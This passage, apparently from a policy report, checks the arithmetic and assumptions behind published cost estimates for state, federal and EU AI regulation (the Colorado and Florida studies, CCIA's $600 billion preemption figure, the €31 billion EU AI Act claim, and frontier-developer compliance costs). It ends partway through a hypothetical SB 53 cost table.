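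About half of that loss is the first assumption expressed in dollars. If every business gets 1% less out of the same workers and equipment, Florida loses about $20 billion a year before anyone changes their behavior. The rest comes from the second assumption and from lower investment and employment. If both assumptions were a tenth as large, the loss would be around $3.8 billion a year.

Longe's brief mentions a Florida bill that would have required AI tools to disclose the origin of their content, but then estimates the effect of "stringent" rules in Florida, elsewhere or both. Because the brief doesn't model a particular law, nobody can check whether the 1% figure is right.

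The text also misdescribes the results in its own table. Longe writes of losing 54,000 jobs every year, which would add up to 540,000 over the decade. In the table, employment is 64,100 below the baseline in 2026, and the gap shrinks to 47,500 by 2035. The 54,000 is the average gap, and the state is never missing more than about 64,000 jobs. Longe also writes that a 1.4% annual decline in wages "would compound over time", which would leave wages about 13% lower after ten years. In the table they are 1.58% lower.

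### How an assumption became a projection

The Common Sense Institute tested the Florida assumption in its Colorado study two months later. Young and colleagues noted that the Florida result was "based solely on an empirical assumption", then used REMI to estimate how a 1% loss of productivity would affect Colorado. They interpreted the loss as growth that the state would miss, since forecasts of AI's contribution to productivity growth ranged from 0.1% to 1.5%.

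REMI produced a different pattern from OG-USA. In Colorado, employment rose at first because less productive firms needed more workers to make the same amount, then fell as business moved to other states. In Florida, the largest job losses came in the first year. The two studies didn't use identical inputs, but anyone quoting a single year's job losses should know that the choice of model can affect even whether jobs rise or fall. REMI tells customers that an impact "isn't one headline number" but a path over time.

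In November 2025, Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants Congress to override state AI laws, stated that the Common Sense Institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity in Colorado resulting from the law". The institute had only tested someone else's assumption of a 1% decline. They then used REMI to apply the same decline to the whole country and reported a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030.

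Those two results are hard to reconcile with the input. A 1% fall in productivity across the economy would normally reduce GDP by about 1%, but $53.7 billion is only about 0.15% of the roughly $36.4 trillion that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects US GDP to be in 2030. The U.S. Chamber may have applied the decline to only some industries, but the article doesn't say.

The article's other job estimate doesn't fit the percentage published with it. Crenshaw and Richards wrote that Colorado-style rules could slow small businesses' AI investment by 0.17%, with a possible loss of 92,000 jobs. In the Colorado human resources run, each lost job corresponded to about $67,000 of extra cost. At that rate, 92,000 lost jobs would correspond to about $6.2 billion. For that to be 0.17% of small businesses' AI investment, they would have to invest $3.6 trillion in AI, more than a tenth of US GDP.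 The Common Sense Institute's venture capital figure was 17%, or 0.17 as a decimal, so someone may have misplaced a factor of 100, but that is a guess.

### What a state loses and what the country loses

A national estimate of job losses can be larger than a state's but a smaller share of employment. Colorado has about 3 million payroll jobs and the United States about 160 million. The institute's projected loss of 40,000 jobs is therefore 1.3% of Colorado's employment, while the U.S. Chamber's 713,000 is about 0.45% of the nation's. If the whole country lost jobs at the rate projected for Colorado, it would lose 2.1 million.

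The two estimates use different inputs, which could explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that much of one state's loss can be another state's gain. If a Denver insurer raises its prices and loses a customer to a Utah insurer, Colorado loses business but the United States doesn't. REMI's single-state version does not calculate effects on the rest of the country, so it would include Colorado's loss but not Utah's gain. If every state adopts the same rule, the Utah insurer has the same extra costs, so the customer has less reason to switch.

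If the two inputs were equally severe, about two-thirds of Colorado's loss would come from business moving elsewhere, but nobody has shown that they are, so the fraction is only an illustration. A better test would be to run a version of the model that covers every state, raise costs in Colorado alone, and publish the gains elsewhere alongside Colorado's losses.

Relocation still matters to Coloradans. The Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, worried that the law would divert AI spending to other states, and a governor could reasonably share that worry. But Congress can't use an estimate that includes relocation to determine what the nation would lose.

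### The U.S. Chamber's small-business survey

Crenshaw and Richards also cited a survey. They wrote that under rules like those in Colorado and California, one-third of small businesses "would scale down AI use" and another fifth would be less likely to use AI at all.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2025) contains the questions. Teneo Research surveyed 3,870 businesses with fewer than 250 employees online between 6 and 26 June 2025. It described rules requiring businesses to disclose AI use, assess risks, explain AI's effects to customers and have people oversee important decisions, then asked how such rules would affect their use of AI. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

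- 33% said their use of AI would get more expensive.
- 29% would use fewer types of AI platforms.
- 28% would use AI for fewer tasks.
- 21% would be less likely to use AI.
- 6% chose none of these.

One-third of businesses chose an answer about cost, but a business could choose it and still plan to use as much AI as before. The answers closest to scaling down got 29% and 28%. Respondents could choose several answers, so the 21% can't be added to them as "another fifth". The only answer for businesses that would carry on unchanged was "none of these", and there was no answer for businesses that might use more AI if rules made customers trust it.

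According to the article, 65% of small businesses were worried about conflicting AI laws. The statement they agreed with was about different state laws on "privacy, AI, and technology", so some may have been thinking mainly of privacy. The method note doesn't explain how Teneo recruited the businesses or weighted their answers. The businesses surveyed may have been unusually keen on technology, since 37% said they used a cryptocurrency or stablecoin platform.

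All of these answers are stated intentions, given before the businesses had dealt with the rules. They are evidence that owners were worried, but they can't show how much AI use would fall. TechInformed's *Fragmented AI and privacy rules may slow small business AI adoption* reports that the U.S. Chamber was still citing the survey in testimony for a later congressional hearing.

### The $600 billion gain from preemption

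The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. In May 2025, CCIA estimated in *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) that preemption would improve the federal budget by up to $269 billion over ten years. In November, its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) more than doubled that figure. Both estimates combine savings on government contracts with higher tax revenue.

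| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers who use AI | 25% | 15% |
| Increase in AI adoption due to preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Savings on $1.3 trillion of contracts | 5%, or $65 billion | 3%, or $39 billion |
| Extra GDP over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

Nearly all of the increase comes from tax revenue. In May, CCIA used a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth each year. It counted this as the same $120 billion of extra GDP every year, rather than adding each year's gain to the last. In November, it switched to a more cautious forecast from Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. This time it assumed the gain would grow from $47 billion in 2026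 to $659 billion in 2035. CCIA's estimate of the benefit more than doubled despite the more cautious forecast.

The main problem is in the row for 2035. CBO expects GDP of $43,936 billion that year. CCIA's figure for GDP with preemption is $44,595 billion, and

43,936 × 1.015 = 44,595.

The 1.5% is the whole gain that Penn Wharton expects from AI. CCIA adds all of it to GDP with preemption and none to GDP without, so it assumes that AI would contribute nothing through 2035 unless Congress overrode state laws. In its text, CCIA makes the weaker claim that "most" of the benefits would arrive after 2035 without preemption. To estimate contract savings, it assumes a still smaller effect, with preemption raising adoption by only 20%.

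A fairer calculation would attribute only part of AI's gain to preemption. CCIA assumes federal revenue is 17.3% of GDP, so the revenue is easy to recompute.

| Share of AI's gain due to preemption | Extra GDP in 2035 | Extra revenue, 2026–2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as CCIA assumes | $659 billion | $561 billion |
| 20% | $132 billion | $112 billion |
| 5% | $33 billion | $28 billion |

The 20% and 5% are illustrations, and no study that CCIA cites measures the true share. That share could be negative if some state laws encourage adoption by making AI more trustworthy, though supporters who claim this would need to measure it too. The choice of share matters because CCIA wants Congress to count the $600 billion when it scores the budget effects of preemption, and suggests spending it on things like a $2,500 check for every adult citizen.

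CCIA's estimate of the contract savings has a smaller problem. It multiplies a 15% productivity gain by a 20% increase in adoption to get 3%, which is correct only if another 20% of all workers start using AI. If 40% already use it and adoption rises by a fifth, to 48%, only 8% of workers are new users. Productivity then rises by 1.2%, and the savings are about $16 billion instead of $39 billion.

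CCIA's figures also make the Florida estimate look too high. CCIA calculates that AI raises US GDP by 0.15% in 2026. Longe estimates that AI rules would lower Florida's GDP by 1.9% that year, more than twelve times as much. Rules could have so large an effect only if they also took away much of the benefit businesses already get from AI, or did harm unrelated to AI's gains.

### What the authors can say in their defense

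These studies mostly describe their assumptions as conservative. CCIA has a point about Penn Wharton's forecast of a 1.5% gain. The economist Jason Furman puts the range of estimates for AI's effect on productivity growth at 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, which would add up to between 1% and about 10% over a decade, so 1.5% is near the bottom. But a conservative forecast of how much AI will add to GDP doesn't make it conservative to credit preemption with all of that gain. Similarly, a 1% increase in costs comes to $2,700 per worker, which is less modest than the percentage sounds.

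A better defense is that good data did not exist. No state had enforced a law like Colorado's, so the Common Sense Institute could not have measured its costs, and legislators still have to decide without that evidence. A researcher can reasonably publish a scenario in those circumstances. But the institute could have shown legislators how much the results depended on the assumed cost by reporting them for costs of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. It could also have asked twenty banks and hospitals what they expected to spend.

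Official estimates can hide uncertainty too. A 2026 fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly treats the funding already in the state budget as the amount agencies needed to begin complying with SB 24-205. That method would not show whether legislators had budgeted too little.

Differences between state laws impose real costs, though the studies don't measure them. CCIA suggests that companies would delay products while adapting them for each state, that smaller markets would discourage investment, and that one state's liability rules could make a product uninsurable. Levine (2025), in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, argues that the most important losses may be products that never appear, which are hard to count. Small firms have less revenue over which to spread fixed compliance costs.

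The cost depends partly on whether a company can satisfy every state by following the strictest law. Crenshaw and Richards say national businesses are effectively bound by the most restrictive laws. But Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, quoted in Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026), argues from experience with state privacy laws that complying with the strictest law may not be enough, because the laws follow different models.

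A hypothetical firm sells hiring software in ten states, each with its own AI law. If it can comply everywhere by spending $500,000 to meet the strictest law, the other nine laws cost it little. If each of the nine requires another $100,000 of work, the firm pays $1.4 million in total. In that case, if Congress adopted the strictest law as the national standard, preemption would save the firm only the $900,000 spent on the other nine. These numbers are invented, but a study could collect real ones.

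Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* rejects the complaint about differing state laws, pointing out that carmakers and most other consumer industries already cope with local rules. That answers the claim that companies can't comply, but the essay doesn't estimate the cost of compliance or address the arithmetic in any of these studies.

### Whether any of this concerns frontier rules

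None of these estimates measures the cost of a frontier AI rule. The Colorado study is about a use-based law, and even its developer figures are for companies that build systems for decisions such as hiring and lending. The U.S. Chamber applied assumptions from that study to the whole country and surveyed small businesses about rules on using AI. The James Madison Institute did not model a specific law.

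CCIA's $600 billion figure is the only one that in principle covers frontier rules, because Congress could override them along with other state AI laws. But CCIA doesn't estimate their share. It counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, using a list last updated on 10 July that year. All three state frontier laws, including SB 53, came after that date, so the count includes none of them and the estimate would be the same if SB 53 did not exist.

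## The estimate that the EU AI Act would cost 31 billion euros

In July 2021, three months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the Center for Data Innovation estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. The Center reached its estimate by misusing a table in a study that the Commission had ordered.

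### What the 17% measured

The table appears in the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the Brussels think tank CEPS wrote with two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. They imagined an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop and estimated what a company would spend in a year to meet five requirements:

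- Training data: €2,763
- Documents and record-keeping: €4,390
- Information for users: €3,627
- Human oversight: €7,764
- Robustness and accuracy: €10,733

The total is €29,277, or 17.2% of €170,000. It applies to a company that did none of this work before the law. In the Commission's proposal, the requirements applied only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, mark exams or control safety functions in machinery.

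The 17% could be too low. It is based on staff time costing €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector, and most experts at the study's workshop thought AI specialists cost more. Doubling the assumed pay of everyone involved would raise the overhead to 31%.

### From 17% to €31 billion

The study estimates the cost for all of Europe by multiplying 17.2% by forecast EU spending on AI, which rises from €15.5 billion in 2021 to €66.3 billion in 2025. The yearly costs over that period add up to €31.3 billion. The table is labelled "100% coverage" because it shows the cost if the law applied to every AI system. A few pages later, the study assumes that only 10% of systems are high-risk and reduces the cost to match.

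The Center used the 100% figures. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller presented the total as the cost of the Commission's actual proposal. The legal news service DataGuidance had also misread the study, reporting in April 2021 that compliance would cost 17% of total AI investment. The financial news site PYMNTS later gave Mueller's total as $36 billion in a headline.

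The total also should not include the €2.7 billion for 2021, because the study assumed the rules would take effect in 2022.

Mueller's press release attributes the almost 20% fall in investment to the "deterrent effect" of compliance costs but shows no calculation. How much a 17% overhead reduces investment depends on a company's budget and the return it expects. A company with a fixed budget of €170,000 that must spend 17.2 cents on compliance for every euro of development can afford €145,000 of development, which is 15% less. But a company that expects to earn €1 million from a €170,000 system would probably pay the extra €29,000 and build it anyway. The overhead also applies only to high-risk systems. If these account for 10% of investment and companies invest 20% less in them, total investment falls by 2%.

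### The CEPS reply

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (September 2021) called the €31 billion figure grossly exaggerated. CEPS was defending a study it had worked on for the Commission, but its main objection is easy to verify. The Center had applied a cost to all AI systems, although the study estimated that only 10% of them would incur it.

CEPS also objected that the Center had not subtracted business-as-usual costs. The study had estimated these costs without measurements of what companies actually did. It assumed that data-intensive industries were better prepared, and that the best-prepared one, information technology, already did half the work. Subtracting these costs reduces the five-year total from €31.3 billion to €24.2 billion, so the correction matters much less than the high-risk share.

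Mueller told Tech Monitor that if companies already did the work, the law was unnecessary. The Commission replied that fundamental rights and safety could not depend on companies' goodwill. A law's costs and benefits both come from companies changing what they do, so a supporter who subtracts existing safety work from the costs can't credit the law with the benefits of that work.

The €31 billion also leaves out the cost of certification by an outside body, which some high-risk systems need and which the study priced at €16,800 to €23,000 per system. The last column of the table below adds this cost for every high-risk system. That column is probably too high, because the Commission's proposal let most developers check their own systems.

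| Share of AI systems that are high-risk | Full compliance cost, 2021–2025 | After business-as-usual costs | With outside certification added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €1.6 billion | €1.2 billion | €2.2 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion | €4.4 billion |
| 15% | €4.7 billion | €3.6 billion | €6.6 billion |
| 25% | €7.8 billion | €6.1 billion | €11.0 billion |
| 35% | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion | €15.5 billion |
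| 100% | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion | €44.2 billion |

All these figures use the higher of the study's two market forecasts. The lower one would reduce them by 57%.

The table includes a 35% row because the Center calculated that about 35% of the economy, by value, was in sectors it considered high-risk, including education, health and finance. Even if 35% of AI systems were high-risk, the Center's method would give €11 billion. CEPS also objected to the 35% figure, because the proposal listed particular uses as high-risk, not whole sectors. For example, a university's AI system is high-risk if it is used to decide whom to admit, but not if it is used to schedule heating repairs.

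The European Commission's official estimate is too low for the economy as a whole. In its impact assessment, the Commission expected compliance to cost €100 million to €500 million in 2025, plus about €100 million for verification. It assumed an overhead of 4–5% instead of 17%, partly because it left out robustness and accuracy, which it said competent companies would ensure anyway. It also left out human oversight because a system's users pay for that, not its supplier, but this is still a cost to the economy, as when a hospital must pay someone to supervise a diagnostic system. The support study's figure for 2025, with certification and 10% coverage, was €1.5 billion. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson noted that the Center had missed the difference between the impact assessment and the support study.

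### The €400,000 small business

Mueller also wrote that complying with the Act could cost a small business up to €400,000, about 40% of its profits, for one high-risk product. Most of this would pay for a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for how a company develops and tests its products.

CEPS suggested that the Center had added the study's highest estimate for setting up such a system and getting one product assessed (€330,000) to its figure for a year's maintenance (€71,400). CEPS pointed out that a company pays the full set-up cost only if it has no such system already.

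But the study adds the same two figures. It gives a first-year cost of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees and no quality management system. So €400,000 is a fair maximum for that company's first year. The Center's mistake was to apply it to a business with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. For 50 employees, the study's range is €216,000 to €319,000, or €159,000 to €202,000 if the company already has a system to upgrade. (Anyone checking this should know that one of the study's tables has its column headings swapped, so companies with an existing system appear to pay more.)

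The 40% figure implies a profit of about €1 million a year. Compliance would take at most 32% of a 50-person company's profit in the first year and at most 7% in later years, if it launched no new high-risk product. That is still a lot for a small company. The estimates rest largely on interviews with one health-software expert at Philips, though six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey considered them the most realistic.

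The Commission told Tech Monitor that few companies would have to build a quality management system from scratch. Mueller answered that the cost would then fall on new businesses and protect established ones. The study likewise warns that the set-up cost could deter new entrants.

### How many AI systems are high-risk

Mueller's best defence was that nobody knew the high-risk share. "The debate rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk," he said in an article that ITIF republished. He called the 10% assumption arbitrary and expected the share to grow, because the draft's definitions were vague and regulators could add to the list of high-risk uses. CEPS accepted that researchers could reasonably challenge the 10% figure.

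The final Act could raise or lower the high-risk share. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, expects high-risk uses to be a small minority but notes that the Commission can add more. However, Article 6(3) now exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do a narrow clerical task.

Later attempts to measure the share have mostly used German samples:

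- Hauer and colleagues, in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), found that the 2021 draft would regulate about 30% of the AI systems they examined. They warned that their database was not representative.
- appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) classified 18% of its sample as high-risk and 42% as low-risk under the drafts then being negotiated. The other 40% were unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.
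- The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, published in 2026, studied 628 German start-ups under the final Act. It could classify 559 of them, and 142 of those, or 25.4%, had at least one high-risk use.

The last result suggests that the Commission's range of 5% to 15% was too low for German start-ups. But it counts companies, while the €31 billion calculation depends on the share of AI spending that goes to high-risk systems. A start-up with one high-risk product and three low-risk ones counts as high-risk. The 628 start-ups had 2,451 uses of AI, so if each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had only one high-risk use, 6% of uses would be high-risk. The institute also ignored the Article 6(3) exemptions, which would lower the share.

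A share of 25% is therefore a cautious assumption. It gives a five-year cost of €6 billion, or €11 billion with certification, which would be two and a half times what the study expected but far below €31 billion. Even a share of 58%, the top of the 2023 range, would give €18 billion before subtracting business-as-usual costs.

### The headline of March 2026

The Parliament Magazine published *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) on 13 March 2026. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl runs DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, and was asking the EU to postpone and narrow the high-risk rules.

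The €31 billion appears only in the headline, with no source or time period. It is almost certainly the 2021 figure. The article also repeats the Center's other two claims, that compliance costs could reduce AI investment by 20% and take up to 40% of a small firm's profits, again without naming a source.

The article contains a newer estimate from DIGITALEUROPE, which calculates that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. That is about half the yearly average of €31 billion spread over five years. The estimate is sponsored, but it isn't absurd, because the 2021 study would give about the same figure for 2025, including certification, if it assumed a high-risk share of 23%.

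The article's figures for small companies are less reliable. It says a company with 50 workers faces initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000, plus up to €150,000 a year, and cites the 2021 study for the lower figure. In that study, €319,000 was the maximum for a company of that size, and it already included the first year's maintenance. For the €600,000, the article cites a German AI Association study, but its footnote reaches that sum by counting €300,000 of annual operating costs as initial costs.

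### What happened to investment

By 2026, public estimates of European AI investment were too patchy to test the predicted 20% fall. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* gives an estimate, made with the Commission, of €257 billion for the EU in 2023, €188 billion of it private. Its historical series, which leaves out some staff costs, shows investment growing much faster after 2019 than before. The series ends in 2023, and the OECD plans to add 2024 and 2025 when the data become available.

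The €257 billion is eight times the €32 billion that the 2021 study forecast for that year, but the two figures cover different spending. The OECD includes staff training, computer hardware and company reorganisation, whereas the study used a market forecast for AI products, so the gap doesn't show that Europe beat the forecast. Applying the 17% overhead to the OECD total would give a cost of €44 billion in a single year, but this would repeat the Colorado study's mistake of applying a percentage to a larger base than the one it was calculated for.

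Even complete data showing that EU spending on AI grew would not refute the Center's forecast, because the forecast allowed for growth. The study projected that spending would reach €66 billion in 2025. If the Act had reduced that by 20%, the EU would have spent €53 billion, still more than three times the 2021 level.

Comparing investment in Europe and the United States gives only weak evidence of the Act's effect. Inside Telecom reports that large US technology companies planned to raise capital spending by about 75% in 2026. Much of the US spending is on data centers. If European investment grew more slowly, the Act could be the cause, but so could energy prices or access to venture capital.

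A comparison within Europe would be better, since the Act puts heavier duties on some AI companies than on others in the same country. The appliedAI Institute found that high-risk start-ups had raised an average of €7.2 million, against €5.7 million for low-risk ones. On those figures, investors don't seem to be avoiding high-risk companies, but a few large deals raised the averages, and health and transport companies may need more money. A useful test would follow similar companies in both groups before and after the rules apply.

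The Center's five-year forecast ended in 2025, before the rules it was worried about, the duties for high-risk systems, had begun to apply. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models followed that August. The 2021 draft had no duties for those models, so the €31 billion includes nothing for frontier developers. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, as Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) notes. Under a provisional agreement of May 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

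Some companies will have spent money preparing, but none had to meet the high-risk duties between 2021 and 2025. The cost forecast is therefore untested, and the delay doesn't show that compliance will be cheap. It is also unclear whether investment fell as predicted, because investors had known about the proposal since 2021 and could have held back before any duty applied.

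## Estimating what a frontier developer pays to comply

Frontier rules cover so few companies that an analyst can estimate their cost one developer at a time, without multiplying a percentage by a whole economy's AI spending. The work has four steps:

1. List the duties the law puts on the developer.
2. Subtract the work the developer would have done without the law.
3. Price the remaining staff hours and any outside evaluations.
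4. Divide the total by a stated denominator, such as yearly revenue or the cost of developing a model.

The last step looks like a formality, but it can change the answer twentyfold.

### The Future Society's 0.07% to 1.34%

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* is an early estimate of this kind. The AI governance nonprofit published it in December 2023, as EU negotiators approached their final round of talks on the AI Act. The nonprofit wanted stricter duties for general-purpose models than the negotiators were considering, so this is a sponsored estimate. The paper estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding text then available.

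The estimate assumes that each model needs five extra full-time staff for three months, or up to 5.3 months for larger models. Three are operations and legal officers paid €200,000 a year, and two are research scientists paid €424,906, the highest salary The Future Society found in an Anthropic job advertisement.

For outside evaluation, it assumes ten expert-days a month at $3,000 a day, a flat fee of €30,000, and one and a half company staff to help the evaluators. It also assumes that the share of models that fail and need a second evaluation rises from one in ten at 10²⁴ operations to nine in ten at 10²⁶. Documentation and a quality management system add €360,000 for a model of any size.

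| Training compute | Internal evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality management | Total | Investment in the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| GPT-4 (about 2×10²⁵) | €507,500 | €160,939 | €360,000 | €1.03 million | €457 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ operations | €644,042 | €410,201 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

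(The 1.34% should be 1.36%. The Future Society seems to have cut off decimals before adding.)

Some of these assumptions make compliance look more expensive than it would be. San Francisco salaries are two to three times European ones. A company also needs only one quality management system, but the estimate includes a new one for every model. The €330,000 price of that system is the same top-of-the-range figure the Center for Data Innovation used in its €400,000 estimate for small businesses.

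However, a large omission biases The Future Society's estimate downward. It covers the work of finding and documenting problems but includes no money or time for fixing them. Article 28b would have required developers to reduce foreseeable risks and reach appropriate levels of safety and cybersecurity. If nine in ten of the largest models fail their first evaluation, engineers have to repair them before the second.

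### Whether the chips count

Compliance costs only 1.7 times as much for the largest models as for the smallest, but investment in the largest models is 33 times as large. Compliance costs therefore fall from 1.34% of investment for the smallest models to 0.07% for the largest.

About €413 million of The Future Society's €457 million estimate for GPT-4 is for hardware bought outright, including 25,000 Nvidia chips at $12,500 each. The rest is for a year's staff costs and electricity. The estimate treats the chips as worthless once training ends, although OpenAI could use them to train later models or serve customers. The Future Society acknowledges this but argues that cloud companies often can't rent out enough chips for a frontier training run, so developers have to raise the money to buy them.

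Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but the final training run used up only $40 million in lost hardware value and electricity. They put the hardware cost of developing GPT-4 at $90 million, including experiments and failed attempts. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of total development costs in the four models they studied closely, which implies a total of roughly $140 million to $190 million for GPT-4.

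At The Future Society's exchange rate, its compliance cost for GPT-4 is $1.11 million.

| Denominator for GPT-4 | Amount | Compliance cost as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the hardware (Cottier and colleagues) | $800 million | 0.14% |
| Total investment (The Future Society) | $493 million | 0.22% |
| Whole development, including staff and experiments | $140–190 million | 0.6–0.8% |
| Final training run only | $40 million | 2.8% |

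An investor deciding whether to fund a new developer needs to know how much capital it must raise, so the first two rows are relevant. The third row best answers how much a rule adds to the cost of a model. An opponent could quote the 2.8% accurately, but that figure leaves out the salaries of the people who designed the model.

None of these shares supports The Future Society's conclusion that stricter rules "would not hinder innovation", because a rule that takes little staff time to follow could still delay a release by months.

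### The price of an outside audit

The Future Society's price for outside evaluation now looks low. It includes about €58,000 for the evaluators in a standard evaluation, and the rest covers company staff and repeat evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives rough prices of $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit, which corresponds to the best current practice, and about $1 million or more for the next level. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the whole company rather than a single system. Brundage and colleagues advocate these audits, and several of them work for organizations that evaluate AI models.

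Replacing The Future Society's outside evaluation with a $1 million audit would raise the estimated compliance cost for GPT-4 to about $1.9 million, or 1.0% to 1.4% of its total development cost. But a company-wide audit can cover several models, so assigning all of it to one model overstates the cost. Whether audits are counted per company or per model will affect any estimate for Illinois, which requires yearly audits from 2028.

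### The Commerce Department's 333 hours

US agencies usually estimate paperwork in hours. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters. The companies would also have had to answer the bureau's questions about the security, testing and ownership of their models. The bureau estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year and expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies (Federal Register, 2024).

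Dividing 5,000 hours by 15 companies gives 333 hours per company, the figure that critics and commentators quote. The notice does not explain how the bureau arrived at 5,000 hours or convert them into dollars.

Three trade associations objected to the estimate of 333 hours per company. CCIA's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) called it a vast underestimate. The Software & Information Industry Association's *Response to RIN 0694-AJ55* (2024) said its members' experience pointed to considerably more time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and reached the same conclusion. The Chamber also described 333 hours as a maximum, but if the total is 5,000 hours, 333 is the minimum per company, because fewer companies would each spend more. Five companies, for example, would each spend 1,000 hours.

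None of the three gave its own figure. But the bureau had sent developers a mandatory survey on the same subjects in January 2024, so any member that answered it could have counted the hours it spent. Without a figure, a reader can't tell whether "vastly underestimates" means 500 hours or 5,000.

The hourly cost also needs checking. The best-paid scientist in The Future Society's analysis costs about $250 an hour, assuming 1,800 working hours a year. At that rate, the bureau's estimate of 333 hours comes to about $83,000. If the reports took ten times as long, they would cost about $830,000, which is still less than The Future Society's estimate for GPT-4.

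The estimate is untested. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the bureau never finalized the rule.

### Asking chatbots to estimate the hours

Rinehart (2025) used another method in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, asking three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to comply with the Commerce rule in the first year. The estimates were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude.

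Rinehart concluded that the chatbots "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than official sources. For the first year of the Commerce rule, only one of the three predicted a much higher cost. ChatGPT's figure was lower than the official one, and Grok's was 14% higher. The estimates for later years give his conclusion better support, because all three chatbots put yearly costs above California's official estimates for two privacy rules.

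Chatbots can help list tasks that an official estimate may have missed, such as training staff or coordinating several departments. An analyst can then ask a compliance officer how long each task takes. But the chatbots had no timesheets to draw on, because no company had followed the rule yet. Their highest answer was four times the lowest, and even agreement would have been weak evidence, since chatbots are trained on much of the same text.

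Rinehart was encouraged by a study that used language models to simulate 1,052 real people, based on interviews with them, and checked the simulations' answers against the people's own. Nobody has done that for compliance officers at frontier developers. Rinehart calls his figures "heroic" and offers them as a gut check.

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used a similar method to estimate that complying with New York's frontier law would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $250 an hour, the highest figure comes to about $700,000. Rinehart was arguing against the bill, but even his upper estimate is small for a company that spends over $100 million on training a model.

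A published Claude conversation, *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, gives nearly the same upper figures and may be one of Rinehart's sources. It breaks the work into eight tasks but adds up their hours incorrectly. The stated total for the first year is 2,100 to 2,800 hours, but the tasks add up to 1,900 to 2,600. For later years, the stated total is 1,200 to 1,600 hours, but the tasks add up to 800 to 1,115.

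The estimate is also out of date. About 500 to 650 of the first-year hours are for outside audits and whistleblower protection, which the final New York law does not require. Removing them leaves 1,400 to 1,950 hours, plus the time it takes to register with the state.

Official analyses of SB 53 don't show what frontier developers pay to comply. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) covers the July version of the bill, which still required audits. Appropriations committees also estimate a bill's cost to the state rather than to companies. Frontier developers could provide the figure, but they have apparently not published what they spend on complying with SB 53.

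### Two developers under SB 53

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the duties of developers whose revenue exceeds the law's $500 million threshold. A large developer must review its safety framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. Every three months by default, it must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. It must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, with monthly updates on what it is doing about them. It must also keep unredacted copies of its published documents for five years.

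The law requires a developer to explain how it uses outside evaluators, but not to hire any.

This estimate uses two imaginary developers. The smaller one has just over $500 million in yearly revenue and little safety paperwork. The larger one earns $5 billion a quarter and already publishes a framework and model reports. All the hours below are invented, and a reader with better numbers can replace them.

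| | Smaller developer | Larger developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $500 million | $20 billion |
| New models a year | 2 | 8 |
| Safety framework | 1,200 hours | 3,000 hours |
| Reports on new models | 600 hours | 4,000 hours |
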